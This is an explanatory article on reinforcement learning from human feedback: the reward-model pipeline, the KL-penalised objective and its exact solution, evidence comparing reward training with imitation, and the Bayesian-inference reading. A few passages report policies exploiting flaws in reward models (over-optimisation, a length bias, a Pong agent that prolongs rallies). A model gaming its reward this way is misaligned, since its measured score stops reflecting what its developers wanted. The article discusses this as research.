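# The role of the reward function in RLHF: separate object or device for policy improvement

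## How RLHF works and where the reward enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. Few people could write down a rule for a helpful reply or a faithful summary, for example, but most can tell which of two is better. In the usual version, people compare answers, and a second neural network learns from the comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, called the reward. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

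Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to pretrained language models, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Researchers agree on the steps of the procedure but disagree about whether the reward has to be a separate object, and much of that disagreement rests on one short piece of mathematics.

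### The pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The network can then assign a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. This does not make it an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a web page is often not what a user wants. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides the training that follows into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, the collection of preference data, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

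In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, which are example answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The later stages use two copies of the resulting model. One continues training and is called the policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The other stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref, and is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

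Preference data are records of which answer to a prompt a judge preferred. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best or ranks them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are also noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of their comparisons.

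The reward model then learns to predict these choices. To build it, developers usually start with a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and answer.

Policy optimisation is the last stage and runs as a loop. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that answers that score better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Reinforcement learning is the usual method because text consists of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient descent cannot pass a score back through the sampling of those tokens. The problem is otherwise simple by the standards of reinforcement learning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi,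 Chen and Wei, 2025) treats it as a single-step decision, with one prompt, one answer, one reward and no later state to plan for.

About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. The demonstrations covered some 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model scored every answer in that stage, and no person had read those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

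Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both demonstrations and a reward, so this result does not separate their effects. Labellers also preferred models that had gone through the reward stage to models that had only imitated demonstrations. This comparison is more relevant here, but it still does not isolate the effect of the reward model. The gain might have come from the human preference data, and training on that data without a reward model might have produced it too.

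### From comparisons to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, builds it up from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives the form that RLHF uses:

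P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred to the other, and the probability depends only on this difference.

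Training fits the scores by maximum likelihood. If y_w is the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

and training minimises its average over the data. The loss is small (0.13) when the reward model already puts the winner 2 points ahead and large (2.13) when it puts the winner 2 points behind, so the mistakes do most of the work. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and processed all pairs from one prompt together because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them.

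Reward models predict labellers' choices imperfectly. In a test that divided the labellers into five groups, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the scores reflect more than the habits of particular labellers. Both accuracies are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so much of the error may come from disagreement that no single score could predict.

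### The objective and its exact solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only objective is to maximise the reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and people rarely want a language model that can produce only one answer to a prompt.

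The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model gives almost no probability. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

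Subtracting it from the expected reward gives the KL-regularised objective, which for a given prompt is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the expectation taken over answers y from the policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. In practice the trainer subtracts β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled answer. Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the deduction can also go token by token, as it did for InstructGPT.

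Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range of texts on which the reward model is reliable. In their experiments on writing style, they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Even at the outset, then, the reward in those experiments described only part of what the researchers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty mainly to limit over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

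The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it line by line, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version of the same proof; the result itself is older than either. Fix a prompt x and write the objective as one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) { r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }

Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

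J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log{ π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in square brackets does not add up to 1 over all answers and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total repairs this. Call the total Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z(x) π*(y|x) for the square bracket leaves

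J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and the maximum of the objective is β log Z(x).

The solution is the reference model's probability for each answer multiplied by exp(r/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The derivation doesn't depend on where r came from. It may be a network that learned from labellers, a program that checks a sum, or an arbitrary formula.

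The formula for π* is impractical to compute directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens, the length used in their style tasks. The derivation also lets π be any distribution, but a real policy is limited to those the network can produce with some setting of its weights. PPO therefore moves the policy towards π* by sampling and making small adjustments, and may not reach it.

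### Three answers to one prompt

To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The answer with the highest reward, C, is therefore the one the reference model is least likely to write.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.5 | Solution as β goes to 0 |
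|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

With β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives weights of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z ≈ 2.15, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. C's probability has more than tripled, but B is still slightly more likely because its reference probability was three times as high. Halving β squares the multipliers, which gives C most of the probability. As β shrinks towards zero, C's probability approaches 1, which is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. With a very large β, the policy stays close to the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

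When β = 1, the optimal policy does not always answer C because the penalty would outweigh the gain in reward. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5 on the objective. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, so it scores −0.30, which is worse than not training. The exact solution scores log Z ≈ 0.77.

Adding 100 to all three rewards multiplies Z and every multiplier by exp(100/β), so the factor cancels and the solution does not change. The predicted preferences do not change either, since C's reward is still 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than A's. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts for any added constant that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. A reward of 2 does not mean that an answer is good, and rewards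 for answers to different prompts do not show which answer is better. The InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

Doubling all three rewards while keeping β = 1 gives the same policy as halving β, but it also raises the predicted preference for C over B from 73% to 88%. So under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons carry information about the size of the gaps between rewards, provided that the labellers sometimes disagree.

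The formula can also be inverted. For β = 1, dividing each probability in the solution by its reference value and taking logarithms gives about −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Successive values differ by exactly 1, as the rewards did. Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference model can therefore recover everything the comparisons had fixed about the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on this fact.

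### Where the answers come from

Online training uses answers sampled from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set collected beforehand. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. With four samples in the example above, it returns C about 34% of the time.

The first two terms can apply to different parts of the pipeline, which causes some confusion. Ziegler and colleagues always let the policy write fresh answers during reinforcement learning, and varied only whether labellers kept comparing new ones. For summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the policy trained with continuing comparisons 71% of the time. Continuing the comparisons made no clear difference on the style tasks. These results come from a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, but the gap may have a general cause: a reward model trained on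 the old policy's answers may judge the new policy's answers badly.

### Five views of the reward

Is the reward a source of judgement, a step in a calculation, or a goal?

Those who defend a separately learned reward argue that it supplies judgement no other step provides, because judging an answer is easier than writing one and a trained reward model can correct the policy on answers no person has reviewed. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as statistical evidence and the exact solution as the reference model updated on that evidence. Another view treats the reward only as a weight. The policy generates many answers, learns to imitate those with higher rewards, and then repeats the process. Rafailov and colleagues drop the separate reward model because the policy and the reference model together already define an equivalent score. The last position rejects the Bradley–Terry assumption,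 since a group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

All five concern what the reward does during training. The formulas don't determine whether a model trained on reward comes to aim at it, because they specify which distribution over answers is best, and many different internal mechanisms could produce that distribution.

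## The case for a separately learned reward

Defenders of a learned reward argue that demonstrations leave out some of what a model needs to learn. If imitation worked well enough, developers would do better to spend the money for the reward model and reinforcement learning on more and better demonstrations. But judging is easier than writing, so a policy that learns from people's judgements may come to write better than its demonstrators. A reward model can also score kinds of mistakes that no demonstration contains. And because it is a separate network, developers can test it for faults and use it for more than one purpose.

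### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

The method began with tasks that people could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human one. A person cannot show such a robot how to move, but can recognise good movement on a screen. A person cannot watch all of the robot's behaviour, however, because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and used a network to extend those judgements to the rest.

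In the experiments, a labeller watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The reward network learned from these choices while the agent trained on the network's scores. Eight of the tasks used simulated robots and had a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure success. On these tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward.

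Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. It did better because labellers gave credit for progress towards overtaking another car, and an agent exploring at random seldom completes an overtake.

The researchers then taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip, and no human could have demonstrated one in the robot's body, so the case for a learned reward is hard to dispute here. But the experiments had no agent that learned from demonstrations. They therefore do not show how the two methods would compare when people can supply both comparisons and demonstrations, as they usually can for written answers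 to questions.

### Guidance on the policy's own outputs

Imitation has a weakness even when good demonstrations are plentiful. During training, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the tokens a person wrote before it, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model trains only on good beginnings, it never learns what to do after a bad one. ALVINN, a self-driving system from the 1980s, had the same problem. It learned to steer a van from human drivers, who rarely strayed from the road, so its training data did not show how to get back onto the road.

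A short calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose an answer has T tokens, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each token as long as everything before it is the sort of text a demonstrator would write. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the policy so far from familiar text that every later token is wrong as well. A mistake at the first token then costs T errors, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of errors is at most

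ε [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 20 errors for an answer of 200 tokens and about 80 for one of 400.

The remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, add those corrections to the data, and train again. This procedure is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Because the learner now trains on the situations it reaches, ε is its error rate there too, and the expected number of errors falls to εT, or 0.2 for 200 tokens and 0.4 for 400. A fuller version of the result multiplies this by a factor for how hard it is to recover from a mistake, but the growth stays linear as long as that factor has a fixed limit.

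For text, DAgger would mean asking people to supply the right next word halfway through thousands of flawed drafts. A reward model requires less human work because the policy can finish each draft and the reward model can score it. However, DAgger's linear bound is not guaranteed to hold in this setting, because it assumes an expert who supplies the correct action, while a reward model gives only one number for the whole answer, and that number may be wrong.

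The quadratic figure is also a worst case. Language models rarely go as completely off course as a car that has left the road. They more typically fail by repeating themselves, and researchers disagree on whether exposure bias is the cause. There is some evidence that language models can recover from their own mistakes.

Learning a reward in order to imitate is an older idea than RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. It chooses the reward R that maximises the average, over all demonstrated steps, of

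log π_R(a|s)

where s is the situation (for a language model, the text so far), a is the action the expert took (the next token), and π_R is the best policy for R. Ordinary imitation maximises the same kind of average but adjusts the policy directly. An inverse method typically proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and lowers the reward for behaviour that the expert does not show. Then it repeats the cycle.

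Learning a reward first is useful because the reward also applies to situations that the demonstrations never reached. Given a model of what each action leads to, and the assumption that the expert was acting to maximise some reward, an algorithm can compute which actions lead back to good outcomes. In text, the consequences are trivial to predict because choosing a token just appends it. A learned reward may also carry over to a new environment where copying the expert's actions would fail, and researchers can study it to find out what the expert was trying to achieve.

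The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is still only to match the expert. RLHF learns its reward from comparisons between answers, and a labeller can prefer an answer that is better than any demonstration.

### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in practice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. As demonstrations, they used short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Some models only learned to imitate these summaries. Others learned to imitate them first and were then trained against a reward model, which had learned from about 65,000 human comparisons. Labellers judged each model's summaries against the ones the Reddit users had written.

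Human evaluators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters even more often, about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. The feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model and its supervised counterpart.

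The demonstrations were summaries by Reddit users, which labellers gave the top overall mark only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger feedback-trained model's summaries. Professional writers might have been harder to beat. The experiment also compared training on expensive new judgements with imitating existing text. The judgements took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues say that the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

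Because the reward model was a separate network, the researchers could test it directly. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which other people preferred it. The tests also showed a bias towards longer summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. Developers can look for such biases before they train a policy on the scores. In principle they could run the same tests on the score that a policy and its reference model jointly define, but only after training that policy.

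The reward model also worked on summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The supervised model's probabilities could not replace the reward model. When labellers compared summaries from the feedback-trained models, they chose the one the supervised model rated more probable at most half the time, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

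Reuse has limits, however. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward network only on comparisons from the start of a run, it worked poorly later because the agent's behaviour had moved away from the clips in the training data. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, describes collecting new comparisons in weekly batches, partly to keep the reward model accurate on the latest policy's answers.

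InstructGPT extended the evidence from one task to many. Almost half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only about 4% for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred its answers to the demonstration-only baseline's 73.4% of the time. Two other models, fine-tuned on large public collections of language tasks, won only 26.8% and 29.8% of their comparisons with the same baseline, so adding supervised data of the wrong kind did not help. But here too the reward stage used extra human labour, because labellers had to rank answers.

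### Is the gain only a repair?

All of these numbers could be right and the explanation still wrong. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own outputs, so it might reduce exposure bias even if the reward added no judgement beyond what the demonstrations already contained. That reduction may account for most of the gain. To surpass the demonstrators, a policy needs an accurate reward and demonstrations that leave room for improvement. Both conditions may fail, because policies often exploit flaws in reward models and developers take great care over their demonstrations.

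Doubts about whether a separately learned reward adds much rest partly on a plot in *Llama 2*. The plot shows scores from a reward model, which RLHF optimises, rather than people's preferences. On those scores, the model that Meta fine-tuned on its own demonstrations was already close to the versions trained with RLHF. However, under the Bradley–Terry model, scores that look close can correspond to a clear preference.

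Meta's researchers similarly found, after examining 180 examples, that the supervised model's answers were often competitive with those written by people, but they drew a different lesson. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and put more of their effort into comparisons, eventually collecting over 1.4 million. Their observation also counts against the repair explanation. If the supervised model already wrote as well as its demonstrators, exposure bias was causing little visible damage, and any large further gain had to come from something other than correcting it. This evidence is hard to weigh because "often competitive" is an impression, not a measured rate.

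The results on Reddit summaries are harder for the sceptic to explain. Removing exposure bias would at best make a policy imitate the demonstrations perfectly, and a perfect imitator would win half of its comparisons with them. The feedback-trained models won 61% and about 65%. The sceptic could reply that all the models chose the most probable token at each step, and that a perfect imitator doing the same might write better than the average Reddit user. Stiennon and colleagues did not train such a model. Separating the two explanations would require training a policy on human corrections of its own drafts, without a reward model, and spending as much on demonstrations as on comparisons.

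### Reward against demonstrations since 2025

More recent experiments compare the two kinds of training directly, mostly on puzzles and mathematics. The best known, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), trained an 11-billion-parameter model under one set of rules and tested it under another ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning). One task was a card game about combining four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same supervised model and used equal computation.

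| Task under the new rules | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After further supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures the share of correct steps. Much of the contrast arises because imitation performed much worse, since reinforcement learning gained only about three points in the card game. The reward also came from a program rather than a learned model. The program checked each answer and returned a message about it, and the policy could then try again. With a single check, reinforcement learning improved results on the text card game under the new rules by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 with ten checks. The reward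 could not replace demonstrations altogether. When Chu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, every run failed because the program could not score the base model's rambling answers.

Later work traces much of the collapse to which demonstrations researchers chose and how they trained on them. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. To check, they told the models to use new names for the four moves but still accepted only the old names. One model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instruction. When the researchers varied the names during training, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84%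 and 92%.

Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, but demonstrations that included worked reasoning did. With both changes, supervised training beat reinforcement learning on every test except a five-card version of the game, where one of the two models scored 23% after supervised training and 37% after reinforcement learning. Some of these wins were over a weak baseline. After reinforcement learning, the same model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

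Other researchers suggest that weak transfer can result from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar weak transfer to other subjects. With further training, its scores on several of them dipped and then recovered. After eight passes, it had improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding. Training on lower-quality solutions instead lowered the coding score to 20.4%. After training on the better solutions, the model also complied more often with harmful requests.

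Comparisons with reinforcement learning may also have given imitation too little training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning, which used eight sampled answers to each mathematics question, with a basic supervised model that learned from one. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and the basic supervised model scored lower. The supervised model came close with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found, and matched it with about 138,000 answers, the total that reinforcement learning had sampled.

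About 98,000 of those answers were wrong. If imitating wrong answers helps, the benefit cannot come only from using a reward to choose which answers to keep. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain useful steps.

Together, the replies make it hard to maintain that training on a reward generalises and imitation does not. They are much weaker evidence that developers could do without a reward, because some kind of reward usually helped produce the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only the correct answers. Ren and colleagues used a program to discard solutions with wrong answers. Hou and colleagues' best mixture outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. In all these experiments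 a program could check the answers, so they leave open whether better demonstrations would also close the gap on tasks that people have to judge.

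## Reward as evidence that updates the starting model

In the experiments above, training aimed to raise the reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the wrong description of RLHF with a KL penalty. They treat the reference model as a prior, a starting estimate of which answers are likely, and the reward as evidence for revising that estimate. On this reading, training aims for a particular probability distribution over answers, and maximising a reward is only one way to approach it.

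### Collapse under a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues begin their argument with distribution collapse, in which a policy trained only to maximise reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. They distinguish this from poor exploration, in which the policy never finds the good answers, and from faults in the reward, because fixing those problems would not prevent it.

*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper, illustrates this with a language model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Many different sentences that used the word once would have earned the full reward, but the model ended up repeating it as often as it could, with little variety in its text.

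The example doesn't quite fit the argument, because every text that mentions Paris ties for the maximum reward. A policy that wrote varied sentences about the city would have scored just as well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows the same for every reward that takes only the values 0 and 1. Any distribution over correct answers earns the maximum, whether it keeps the starting model's variety or always gives the same answer. In such cases the objective allows collapse but doesn't require it, so the cause must lie partly in how training moves towards the maximum.

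Some readers of the blog post doubted that collapse is a problem. One commented that the best action is not random, so a policy should often converge on whichever answer looks best. The commenter added that if a user wants ten different samples, the reward should include variety, and that staying close to web text is only a shortcut. An author replied that the disagreement is about whether people want a language model to make decisions or to model a distribution over texts. The paper adds that a spread of answers shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, whereas methods that draw on the whole distribution do better. These are good reasons to keep some spread, but weaker reasons to keep the reference model's particular spread, which the Bayesian reading needs.

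### From Bayes' rule to the KL penalty

Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), and rescales the results to add up to 1. To apply it here, Korbak and colleagues borrow from control as inference, a framework that recasts the choice of actions as a problem in probability. They take it from Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* traces the idea back to 1997. The framework adds a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that the behaviour is optimal, and defines its probability from the reward. Leaving out the prompt, which stays the same throughout,

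P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them achieves this, and the exact solution stays the same because it depends only on differences. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π*(y)

The updated distribution, which statisticians call the posterior, is therefore the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. In the example with answers A, B and C, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and with β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.08, 0.11 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.29, gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as before.

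Training approaches this posterior by reducing a KL divergence. The derivation of the exact solution ended with J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which rearranges to

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, raising the objective J by some amount lowers the divergence from the posterior, KL(π ‖ π*), by that amount divided by β. This divergence would be zero if training fully succeeded, whereas KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero when training starts. This kind of procedure is called variational inference. It replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest distribution from a manageable family, which here consists of the distributions that the network can produce.

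In the Bayesian version, the penalty is the prior, and without it there would be nothing to update. If the purpose is to maximise reward, the penalty looks like an ad hoc addition. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that deducting the penalty from each answer's reward makes the problem look like ordinary reward maximisation. But the resulting reward changes whenever the policy does, and nothing in the theory of reward maximisation justifies choosing it.

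### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian reading splits fine-tuning into modelling, which means deciding which distribution people want, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. Failing at either gives bad answers, even if the other is solved perfectly.

Modelling does not require a graded reward. For example, if a dialogue system must never curse but may otherwise behave normally, the target can be the reference model with every text containing a curse removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, so that the acceptable texts keep their relative frequencies.

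For inference, developers can train a policy, or they can leave the reference model unchanged and filter its output. In the cursing example, filtering means discarding any text with a curse and sampling again. With graded rewards, the filter keeps each sampled answer with probability exp(r/β), where r is the shifted reward. In the example with A, B and C, this procedure draws exactly from the posterior and keeps 29% of samples, so each answer takes three or four attempts on average. Halving β lowers the share to 15%. Both methods target the same distribution, but fine-tuning does most of its computation in advance, while filtering needs extra samples for every answer.

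Best-of-n also approximates the posterior, but only roughly. With four samples, it returns C 34% of the time, the same as the posterior for β = 1, but it returns B 53% of the time, compared with 38% under the posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and comes close to the posterior if the rewards are uniformly distributed.

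Filtering becomes hopeless when good answers are rare, because nearly every complete attempt goes to waste. It would be better to steer the text while the model is writing it. Let h be the text so far, and define

V(h) = log E[exp(r(y)/β) | h]

where the expectation runs over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. The total posterior probability of all answers beginning with h is π_ref(h) exp(V(h))/Z. Dividing the total for h followed by a token t by the total for h gives the posterior probability of that token:

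π*(t | h) = π_ref(t | h) exp(V(h,t) − V(h))

Anyone who knew V exactly could therefore sample from the posterior one token at a time. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) states that the computation this requires grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas sampling without such guidance is typically intractable. However, V itself is intractable, and *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies the effect of replacing it with a learned approximation.

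*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies this idea to models that researchers can use only through a company's interface and cannot retrain. It runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel on tasks such as online shopping. At chosen steps, a separate network estimates how promising each copy's position is, and the procedure drops weak copies and duplicates strong ones. With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on the shopping task, it scored 0.625, against 0.562 for best-of-15. With GPT-5.1 on a crafting game, it did worse than best-of-15, 0.790 against 0.889, possibly because the model was already good enough that most of the dropped copies would have succeeded.

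On a set of simulated science experiments, the method using 25 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the same model trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. This fits the claim that sampling and training can achieve the same result, but the test is loose. The researchers scored the best run of each batch, whereas a true posterior sample would be a weighted random draw. Their network also learned to predict average future reward, which is simpler than V.

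### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because of divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation. They borrow the form of their argument from neuropsychology, where researchers infer that two abilities are separate if one patient has lost only the first and another has lost only the second. Here, reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well.

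The second half relies on generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in 2021. GDC starts from an explicit target, such as the curse-free model above, and minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which reverses the order used in RLHF. The order makes a large difference. Suppose a policy never produces the answers that make up half of the target's probability, and produces the rest in the same proportions as the target. KL(π ‖ π*) is only log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the policy gives each answer it produces just twice the probability that the target does. KL(π* ‖ π) is infinite, because the target contains answers that the policy never gives.

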